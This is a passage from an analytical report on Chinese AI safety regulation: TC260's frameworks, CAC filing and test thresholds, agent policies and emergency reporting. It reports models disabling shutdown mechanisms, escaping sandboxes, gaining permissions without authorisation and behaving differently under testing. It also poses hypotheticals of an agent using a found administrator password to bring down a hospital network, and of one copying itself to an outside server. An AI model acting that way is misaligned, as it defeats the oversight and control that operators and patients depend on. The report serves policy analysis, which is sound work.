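In 2025 the drafters changed the heading to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons. The heading refers to control over information, which can be lost even if the AI system works as designed. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The drafters also worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. Extremists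 and terrorists might use it to collect knowledge that the model never learned in training.

The 2026 framework adds a heading for cyberattacks. TC260 warns that people can now start a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language, and might build cyber weapons that operate and spread on their own. Defences based on fixed rules and known attack patterns may stop working. An agent with a legitimate task might also attack another system on its own initiative, which in a severe case could cause widespread incidents without warning. A second box refers to tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of the test environment.

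Cyberattack may get so much space partly because chemical and biological weapons have no comparable record of incidents involving AI. OhmyNews finds that the 2026 edition includes all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss, in a much longer list that also covers ideological security, cultural diversity and carbon targets.

### The countermeasures

Both the 2024 and 2025 editions ask developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This is one of the few measures in the framework that take effect before a dangerous capability exists. It is hard to apply because much of the chemistry and biology behind these weapons appears in ordinary textbooks, and removing all of it would make a model less useful to students and drug companies. The 2024 text does not specify which material to exclude.

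A model could also find some sensitive documents online and explain them to the user, even if the developer had filtered all such documents out of its training data. The filtering that the 2025 edition recommends would therefore not prevent one of the edition's own scenarios. That scenario calls for other measures, such as tracing how customers use a system. A company can do this when customers use a model on its servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot see what most people do with them.

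Sheehan and Singer found only one technical countermeasure for open models in the 2025 edition, which was to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from base models, and they call this unsatisfying. The 2026 edition sets out prohibited behaviour for people who download and use open-source models, according to 华侨网. Regulators can cite these prohibitions, but voluntary guidance is unlikely to deter a terrorist.

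The 2025 edition suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations involving AI that is already running. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when something passes a set limit, as when a stock exchange suspends trading after a sharp fall. One-click control lets a person stop the system. Both work only if the AI cannot interfere with them, which is a reason to keep the switch outside anything the model can edit. The 2026 edition's box on misbehaviour includes models that changed or disabled their shutdown mechanism, and TC260 accepts that such behaviour makes it harder to guarantee that people can interrupt an AI system.

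The word "sandbox" has two meanings in the 2026 edition. A technical sandbox is an isolated environment where developers can run a model without it affecting anything outside. Some of the models described in the same box escaped from this kind of sandbox. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the framework proposes entry conditions for each sector and rules for when companies would be exempt from liability. Regulatory sandboxes let officials see problems early, but their main purpose is to help innovation, and they would not contain a dangerous model.

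Testing is supposed to support all of this. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of testing to the state broadcaster, China Central Television, in a report that 央广网 republished: companies assess themselves, third parties check the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. He also wants the tests to change as the technology does. Three layers protect better than one against a careless or dishonest company, but they help less if the model behaves differently during tests, because all three could then produce misleading results. TC260 acknowledges that this behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations are valid.

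The testing system also has more basic gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails in models. If routine testing for these fairly ordinary security problems is still missing, routine testing for deception and self-replication is probably further off.

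These measures control what goes into a model, what it may do once running, and how people can intervene, but none of them would stop a developer from training a more capable model.

### Grading a hypothetical agent

How strict the measures should be depends on the level of risk. The 2025 edition introduced five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The 2026 edition keeps these three factors.

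Suppose that a city's power company wants an agent to detect faults on the grid and redirect electricity around them.

1. **Application scenario.** Electricity is critical infrastructure, and a wrong command could cut off a hospital. This points to a high grade. The same software would be much less risky if it scheduled meeting rooms.
2. **Level of intelligence.** The agent makes its own plans, uses several tools and sends commands without waiting for an engineer. This also points to a high grade. A system that only recommended what to do would rank lower.
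3. **Scale.** Here the answer depends on what the grader counts. Only a dozen engineers use the agent, but a million people depend on the grid it operates.

A cautious grader would count the million residents and put the agent at "major", the fourth level. If the company made an engineer approve every command, "considerable" would be reasonable. If power companies across the country installed the same agent, one flaw could cause blackouts in many cities at once, and the grade should rise to "extremely serious".

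Another grader could count the dozen engineers and grade the agent one level lower. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. An energy regulator could settle the question of scale by setting a threshold number of households. Until regulators do this, two companies could grade the same agent differently in good faith.

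A more serious problem for catastrophic risk is that two of the three factors describe how people use a system after release. A powerful model still in its developer's laboratory has no application scenario and very few users, so only its level of intelligence would count towards a high grade. Yet models have broken out of test environments, which can happen before release. According to SESEC, the follow-on standard that TC260 invited experts to work on concerns the grading of AI applications, so the gap may remain. Thresholds based on what a model can do, like those in the Shanghai risk framework, avoid this problem because they can apply before release.

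### From identity to retirement

The 2026 edition's appendix on agents has the most practical instructions. OhmyNews compares them to personnel management, since an organisation would hire an agent, delegate work to it, approve its important decisions and eventually retire it. For the power company's agent, the stages would be roughly as follows.

The company first gives the agent its own identity and login. If the agent used an engineer's account, the records would not show whether the agent or the engineer had opened a switch. China already has a national standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

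It then grants the agent only the permissions it needs. The agent can read sensors and operate certain switches in one district, but cannot open customers' bills or change the software that monitors it. This limits the damage if the agent misunderstands what the user wants, an attacker hijacks its goals or tools, or false information gets into its long-term memory, which are among the risks that TC260 lists for agents.

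High-risk actions require a person's approval. The agent could redirect power around a minor fault by itself, but an engineer would have to agree before it cut power to a hospital. The company has to decide in advance which actions count as high-risk, and it should not make the list too long, or busy engineers will start approving requests without reading them.

When the company stops using the agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes still running. Otherwise a forgotten program with a valid login might keep acting on the grid, or an attacker might take it over.

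One strength of this approach is that it doesn't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. Minimum permissions limit the harm from a software bug, a hacker or a model that deliberately breaks the rules. They are much weaker against a model that can obtain extra permissions for itself, which TC260 now lists among the inherent risks. The approach also assumes that a responsible organisation is in charge, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack others will not register its identity or seek a colleague's approval.

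### Export controls, yardsticks and later standards

The frameworks have listed foreign export controls as an inherent risk since 2024, and the 2026 edition adds services to the supplies that the controls could cut off. In 2024 TC260 also told Chinese companies to comply with export controls when they supply models abroad. A ban on selling chips can keep a developer from getting the hardware it needs to run a model safely, but it isn't a flaw in the model. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These passages support China's side in its dispute with the United States, and a count of the framework's risks would group them with warnings about deceptive models.

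Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the 2025 edition mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and the previous edition had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 does publish an English translation of every edition, and the 2026 edition came out shortly before a summit with the United States, but that release was also at cybersecurity week. If the audience is mostly Chinese officials and companies, the warnings are better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a diplomatic speech would be.

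However, the text does not commit anyone to very much. It sets no numerical limits for the grading factors and circuit breakers that a developer could use to determine when a model has become too dangerous. A company could follow most of the advice and still decide for itself that its model was safe enough.

Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who calls the framework a yardstick for regulators, thinks companies also have a commercial reason to follow it, since adopting it may make customers trust them more. He also told China Central Television, in an interview that 华侨网 republished, that safety requirements should rise and fall with the risk found during development. His yardstick argument is plausible because a developer of public-facing AI in China needs the CAC's cooperation to launch a product and would be unwise to ignore guidance that the CAC supervised. But the passages on loss of control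 contain few specific standards that an official could hold a company to.

Later standards could add the missing detail. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI guidance of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Some evidence supports this. TC260's plan for the first edition included standards on labelling AI-generated content, which had taken effect by autumn 2025. Ten days after the second edition appeared, the committee was already looking for organisations to help write a standard on grading.

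So far this process has done more for everyday risks than for catastrophic ones. Labels help people recognise deepfakes but have little to do with weapons or loss of control. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. It also found that TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 did not explicitly address frontier risks, even though the committee had released the second edition of the framework a week earlier.

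In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan reads the 2025 edition as showing that Beijing was considering AI safety but had not yet settled its position. A decision is most likely to appear in the mandatory standard on agents, which is still being drafted. That standard could legally require minimum permissions, human approval and a reliable means of shutdown, all of which would help against the misbehaviour that TC260 described in 2026. No comparable standard is on the way to address the older warnings about weapons knowledge and AI that seeks power.

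## What does Chinese law require of developers before and after release?

A company can ignore TC260's framework without breaking the law. The binding rules on AI come mainly from the CAC, and most of them apply only once a company offers a service to the public. Until then it can train a model of any size and let its staff use it without telling the CAC. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or use as problems appear. Recommendation algorithms got their own rules in 2022, deepfakes in 2023 and AI companions in 2026. There are still no separate rules for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design.

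### Filing under the 2023 Interim Measures

The most important rules for chatbot developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not research and development that the public cannot use.

The filing requirement in Article 17 of the Measures applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase from older internet rules for services through which people could spread opinions or organise. It covers a general chatbot open to anyone, but not a tool that a hospital runs only for its own doctors. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can usually complete a simpler registration with its local cyberspace office instead.

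The provider does most of the checking itself. It runs the security assessment or hires a third party to run it, then submits a report to the cyberspace office of its province. Provincial officials review the report and try out the service before passing the case to the CAC in Beijing. Sheehan regards this single channel as an advantage over the American system.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", the Party's official list of public virtues, and avoids discrimination. The provider must also compete fairly, respect people's rights, and make the service reasonably transparent and reliable. An assessor could fail a chatbot for an answer about the Party's history, but these requirements do not include testing whether the model could help a beginner grow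 a dangerous virus.

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining it), and report it to the authorities. The provider must also handle complaints, and explain its training data and algorithms if inspectors ask. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. These powers apply to the public service, so a company could keep using a model in its own offices after the CAC had suspended its chatbot based on that model.

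Enforcement has become more active. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI applications that had skipped filing, lacked adequate content review, used improper training data, left off required labels or spread false information. In June it opened a platform for public complaints. Legal 500's list of the campaign's main targets does not include dangerous capabilities, although MiniMax responded to the campaign by adding safeguards against malicious code.

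### The 31 categories and the pass marks

The details of the assessment are in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that TC260 drafted and the standards authorities issued in April 2025. It is only recommended, but a developer that needs the CAC's approval can hardly treat it as optional.

The standard has 31 categories of risk in five groups:

| Group | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
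| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy |
| Unreliability in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate medical answers |

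None of the 31 is about catastrophic harm. A few come close, since instructions for a bomb could count as terrorist content or as a threat to national security. But the assessor checks the answers for banned content and doesn't measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

The standard builds on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, which set the pass marks. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 categories. Testers draw at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%. A third bank, also of at least 500, contains harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. This last test prevents a developer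 from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

Developers should also not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. In a random sample of 4,000 items from the training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

These pass thresholds suit everyday content problems better than catastrophic ones. A model can still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but not for even one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon. Averaging the results across all questions adds to the problem, because the 2024 document allows some categories to have as few as 20 questions in the bank of 2,000. If TC260 added a weapons category of that size, a model that answered every weapons question would lose only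 about one percentage point.

The 2024 document also covered more extreme dangers, advising providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for these dangers. This is consistent with a CAICT finding, reported by Concordia AI, that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious users.

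### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the first clause on AI governance in a national statute of this rank. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It also endorses the use of AI to protect networks.

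These commitments bind the government, and Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in Article 20. The article does not require developers to test a model, report its abilities or delay a release. Its main value is that the CAC can now cite a statute as the legal basis for any rules it writes on assessing AI risk. Like any company that runs a network, developers do have older duties under the same law to protect their networks and deal with security incidents.

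### Ethics review before release

On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies published trial measures on ethics review, which apply before a model reaches the public. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, or pay an outside service centre to do it. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China reports that the ministries dropped this exception from the final version.

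Certain projects also need a review by outside experts. According to Legal 500, these include systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. A frontier model meant for a popular chatbot would probably need this review because of its effect on public opinion, regardless of its hacking ability.

According to the summary published with CSET's translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the ethics committees' purpose is to confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. A committee concerned about danger to lives could insist on testing whether a model would help users with weapons. But most projects go only to a committee that the developer set up itself, whose members may be reluctant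 to delay an expensive model. CAICT and another state institute plan to write standards for risk assessment and review procedures, and these standards will determine how demanding the reviews are in practice.

### The May 2026 opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. Item 8 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and software vulnerabilities. The proposed response is to research ways of testing agents and to "explore" a system for evaluating their security.

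A CAC official used a slightly different term, "behavioral loss-of-control", in a question-and-answer session published the same day, which appears in English as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official blamed it on agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions, and mentioned it alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. Both texts use *shikong* in its small sense. The official also repeated a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, so the agencies are trying to make agents safer while getting most of the country to use them.

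Most sentences in China's policy on AI agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, tell agencies and industry to research, explore, encourage or improve something. A company could not easily work out from the document what it must do to comply. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "guidelines" in its title. The translation supports a weaker reading than The Standard's report that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour.

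Two passages could still lead to real duties. Item 6 divides an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For example, an agent might be free to compare train times but need permission to buy a ticket. The user keeps the final say in every case. Such rules would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, as long as it can't bypass the permissions.

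Under item 11, the CAC and other regulators are to decide which uses of agents are acceptable in sensitive sectors, and to introduce filing, testing and product recalls for those sectors. In lower-risk areas such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own assessments and on the platforms that distribute agents. The requirements therefore depend on where people use an agent, much as in TC260's grading scheme. So a coding agent in an ordinary office would probably count as lower-risk, even if it could find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software.

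Geopolitechs attributes this emphasis to a view among many Chinese experts that stories of agents escaping control depend on unrealistic assumptions of unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and switch it off. These precautions are sensible and would prevent many of the more dramatic scenarios, but the opinions do not compel anyone to apply them. By September, TC260 was also listing models that obtain permissions without authorisation or disable their own shutdown mechanisms.

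### From opinions to a mandatory standard

The mandatory standard on agents is likely to have more force. It moved from a proposal to an official project at the beginning of July 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026). The Standardization Administration of China's notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), lists "Basic Requirements for Agent Application Safety" first among 29 planned mandatory standards and instructs the drafters to consult widely and keep strictly to the schedule. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

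Its contents are still undecided. In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, which gives some idea of what the committee is considering. The report describes 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. According to AI Safety in China, the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, both of which would help against loss of control in either sense.

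On 29 July TC260 published a separate draft on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), it recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access control. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes this work as extending Chinese rules beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own. That would be a big change for developers used to tests of a model's outputs. Because the planned standard covers agent applications, it would still leave out a model with dangerous knowledge but no tools.

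China has published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of eight documents on how AI agents connect, including identity codes, identity management, how agents find each other and how they call tools. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that a state standards institute led the work with more than 30 partners, among them Huawei and Tsinghua University. The letter Z marks technical guidance, which has less force than a recommended standard. An identity code would help investigators trace an agent that attacked a server to its owner, but only if the owner had given it a code.

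### A general AI law

A general AI law could impose duties that apply even without a public launch, but no official draft has appeared. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only advancing legislation for AI's sound development, according to Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, quoted by Geopolitechs.

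In May 2026 the wording became stronger again. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports a plan to accelerate "comprehensive AI legislation". China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes the same plan as speeding up laws for the healthy development of AI, together with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. This description could mean one statute or several. The legislature's own work plans for 2025 and 2026 also included AI. But state media printed arguments against a unified law as recently as April, so a vague commitment to speed is weak evidence that one is close.

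None of the three scholarly proposals has legal force. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. In early 2026 it outlined a fourth version of its model law, which would require developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against catastrophes, including any that start with loss of control. AI Safety in China reports that the outline extends these duties to agents.

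In March 2024, scholars centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft AI law, available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). It would require developers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision. It would also let officials replace a computing centre's operator when serious risks arise there, although the purpose is to keep the centre running. The group has since called for laws on extreme risks, with safety standards, warning systems and emergency procedures.

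The third draft, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages and leaves most details to later rules. It bans uses that harm national security or support terrorism. Its high-risk list mainly covers sectors and uses, such as courts, hospitals and infrastructure, but also includes systems whose capabilities for automated decisions or large-scale dissemination could create systemic risk.

Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI projects goes further than any rule now in force. The Interim Measures allow regulators to suspend a public service, while the proposal would allow the government to suspend the project itself, even when a model is still in training.

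### One model from training to open weights

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model that is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software. Its engineers use the model internally for three months. The company then launches a chatbot, upgrades it, and finally publishes the weights.

| Step | Main duties that apply | What no rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ethics review; lawful use of data | Notice to the CAC; tests for dangerous capabilities |
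| Internal use | General cybersecurity and data duties | Filing; a security assessment; outside testing |
| Chatbot launch | Assessment and filing; labels on AI content; complaint handling | Tests of hacking, weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown |
| Upgrade | Updating the filed details; correcting illegal output | A new official review because the model has become more capable |
| Publishing the weights | Export rules, where they apply | A risk assessment of the release; tracking of copies |

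During training, only the ethics committee has a clear duty to consider whether the project should go ahead. It might ask about the model's hacking ability, but no rule sets a limit on that ability.

The largest gap in the law is the three months of internal use, when the Interim Measures do not apply because the public has no access to the model. The engineers connect the model to the company's code and cloud accounts and leave it to work overnight. If it is going to break out of its environment, it could well do so during this period, as American models did in test environments in summer 2026. If the model attacked another company's server, the police could investigate under ordinary cybercrime law, but only after the attack.

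Before launching the chatbot, the company must complete the security assessment and the filing. If 960 of the chatbot's 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable and it refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, it passes. The CAC then knows a good deal about how the chatbot handles politics, discrimination and privacy, but the scores don't measure whether the model could hack into a bank. The company must also label the chatbot's output, under measures and a mandatory standard that took effect in September 2025.

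Two months later the company retrains the model and lets the chatbot run programs. The filing system borrows the rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days after a change to update its filed details. Under TC260's 2024 document, providers should also repeat their own assessment after an important upgrade. The company may therefore notify officials after users already have the new version, and its repeated assessment covers the same 31 categories. A large improvement in hacking ability would not by itself lead officials to review the model again.

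The last step, publishing the weights, is the hardest to place in the existing rules because the Measures regulate services and the weights are files. A Chinese company that downloads them and offers its own public chatbot must deal with the CAC. A person running the model on a home computer or a foreign company serving customers abroad does not have to, and either could remove the safeguards that the original developer had tested. If the developer had published the weights without ever launching a chatbot, it is doubtful that the filing duty would have applied to it. The export controls proposed in October 2026 might cover a model this advanced, but they would not make up for the lack of a test in China. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, conclude that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models and track their spread, and they propose a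 permanent centre to do both.

### Could the filing system cover dangerous capabilities?

Developers in China must assess their models before release, monitor them afterwards and respond quickly to problems. Zhang and colleagues think these duties already give China much of the regulatory system it needs. They want regulators to add evaluations of catastrophic risk and to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to apply particular safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold.

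For public chatbots, this could happen without a new law. Article 17 requires a security assessment but leaves its contents to other provisions, and the detailed tests are in a standard that TC260 can revise. The committee could add tests for hacking or biological weapons, and the CAC could refuse to accept a filing without the results. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing procedure.

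Zhang and colleagues also cite the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 as evidence that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. This part of their argument is weaker, because the marks measure how often a chatbot's answers are acceptable. To measure capability, testers would have to try hard to get dangerous help out of the model, ideally with its safeguards switched off, and judge its best performance instead of its average. A provincial office used to checking answers about politics would need different experts for this, and probably secure facilities.

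Better tests at the filing stage would also come too late for the three months of internal use. To cover that period, the CAC and the other agencies would have to widen the scope of the Interim Measures, which they can do themselves because the Measures are departmental rules. They could also require a new official review whenever an upgraded model crosses a threshold. A clear legal power to stop a training run, like the one Zhou proposes, would probably need a statute.

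Officials may not always need a formal power to stop a developer, because few developers would refuse a direct request. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Measures. But officials can only make that request if they know about the model, and a developer that found its unreleased model unusually good at hacking would currently have no specific duty to tell the CAC. The ethics measures provide for a national registration platform, from which ministries might eventually learn who is working on what.

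## How would China respond to an AI emergency?

A developer has no specific duty to tell the CAC about a dangerous model, but once an AI system seriously damages a computer network, the network's operator must report the damage within hours. The response would then follow China's general emergency system, which officials built for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. TC260 adapted this system to generative AI in September 2025. The adapted procedures work fairly well for a data leak or an outage, but much less well for a model that has escaped its developer and not yet done any harm, because they grade incidents mainly by damage.

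### AI in the national plan

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council published the National Emergency Response Plan on 25 February 2025, replacing arrangements from 2005. AI security (人工智能安全) appears once, at the end of a long list of things for officials to monitor. The list begins with weather, rivers and earthquakes, and includes infectious diseases, food safety, data security and unusual financial movements.

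Zhang and colleagues take the entry as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The list is weak evidence for this because it also includes plant pests and traffic. The plan gives no reason for adding AI. The most likely reason is that the leadership had begun to treat AI as a matter of public safety, as it did at the Third Plenum in 2024 and at a Politburo session in the same month as the plan. Xi called for early warning and emergency response two months later.

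The plan also tells officials to combine professional monitoring with "mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防). The phrase is common in work on landslides and earthquakes, where residents report warning signs such as cracks in a hillside. The instruction applies to everything on the list, and the plan doesn't explain what it would mean for AI. Presumably programmers, hospital technicians and ordinary users would report systems that misbehave. They could notice an agent deleting files, but not what a model does inside its developer's laboratory.

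The plan's list of emergencies does not include AI. It has four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to social order. Cybersecurity and data incidents count as accidents, and the CAC coordinates the response to them. Officials would therefore classify an AI emergency by the harm it caused. The health commission would handle an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, and the police would handle a terrorist attack. If an emergency is serious enough, the central leadership can put ministries, the army and local governments under a single national command. A single command would help with the divided authority over AI, but only after officials had recognised the emergency.

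### The four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and the plan describes what officials should do in each:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Local governments survey and register hazards. The bodies that write emergency plans must also hold regular exercises.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Officials watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings in four colours, with red the most serious. They can evacuate people or suspend work before anything has happened.
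3. **Response and rescue.** The organisation involved acts first and reports to the authorities. Provincial leaders normally take charge of the two most serious levels of emergency, and cities and counties handle the rest.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** Governments repair the damage and compensate people. After the gravest emergencies, national investigators establish the causes and publish their findings.

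Two of the plan's rules would be useful against an unfamiliar AI threat. Officials must immediately report any incident that could become a major one, even if its current grade is low. They should also quickly raise the response level for improbable but very dangerous events.

### TC260's guidelines for generative AI

TC260 published a draft of its emergency guidelines in December 2024. The draft's case studies included discriminatory content and a system that gave misleading medical information (Werner, *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI*, 2024). The final version is for providers of generative AI services and the departments that respond to incidents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, 2025). The guide is advisory, like TC260's other practice guides.

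The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. TC260 took them from GB/T 20986-2023, a general national standard for cybersecurity incidents. The categories are malicious programs, network attacks, data security, harmful content, equipment failure, operating violations, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". A chatbot that teaches users hacking techniques would come under harmful content, so the response team would treat it much like one that produced illegal text.

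The severity of an incident depends on the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives the four levels, with examples for the top two:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
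| 4 | General | |

A provider should prepare by setting up a response team, writing plans for each category and level of incident, training its staff and holding drills. It should then monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as network traffic, and set up automatic alerts. During an incident, the team assesses what has happened, activates the right plan, contains the problem and tests the service before restoring it. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. In the last phase, which TC260 calls "review and improvement", the provider looks for the causes and updates its plans and training.

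A provider should report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, and less serious ones through routine channels. The CAC's binding measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents support this advice. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover anyone in China who runs a network or provides services through one. They also sort incidents into four levels, and the duty to report starts at the third. For personal data, Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) puts that threshold at a leak affecting more than a million people.

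The deadlines, which the CAC explained to reporters, depend on who runs the network:

| Who runs the network | First report | Next step for the two most serious levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | Sector's protection authority and the police, within 1 hour | CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
| Central Party or state body, or an institution under it | Its own ministry's cyberspace office, within 2 hours | CAC, within 1 hour |
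| Anyone else | Provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours | CAC, within 1 hour |

By comparison, New York's new law will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose three hospitals share a network and use an online agent from an AI company to manage their data storage. At 2:00 one morning, the agent runs out of space in the middle of a task. It finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to change the network's settings, and brings down the whole network. An automatic alert wakes the engineers at 2:20.

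The engineers first have to classify the incident. The categories take into account causes, threats, methods of attack and harm, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The cause here suggests "operating violation" or "abnormal behaviour", but "data security" would also fit if the agent altered patient records. At 2:20 nobody knows whether a hacker has hijacked the agent, so the engineers might reasonably start with "network attack" and correct it later.

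The next step is to grade the incident. Level 3 seems right if doctors can manage on paper until the network returns at 5:00, but it should be Level 2 if ambulances have to take patients elsewhere. The length of the outage could also raise the grade. In a 2023 draft of the CAC's grading guide, an incident was "especially major" if critical information infrastructure was completely down for six hours. If the final guide kept this threshold and the hospitals' network counts as critical, the incident would reach the top level at 8:00, even without any new damage.

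The supplier suspends the agent, and the hospitals change the password. If the network is critical infrastructure, the hospitals must report to the sector's protection authority and the police by 3:20. Otherwise they must tell the provincial cyberspace office by 6:20. The first report can be short, covering the systems affected, the time, the effects and the steps taken so far, according to *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's English translation of the measures. The hospitals can add the suspected cause and other details within 24 hours.

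Once the engineers have restored and tested the network, the hospitals have 30 days to submit a full review of the causes, harm, responsibility and lessons. Regulators can reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took sensible precautions and reported on time. They must impose heavier penalties on an operator whose late or false report led to serious harm.

The procedure handles this incident reasonably well, and responders can stop the agent without first working out why it used the password. If the hospitals had built the agent for their own staff, the guidelines might not apply, because TC260 wrote them to support the Interim Measures, which don't cover internal tools. The binding duty to report would still apply.

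### An escaped model that has damaged nothing

Now suppose the agent runs on an open-weight model stored on the hospitals' own computers. Instead of bringing down the network, it copies its files to a rented server elsewhere and keeps working there. This is a loss of control, because the hospitals can no longer stop the agent by switching off their own machines.

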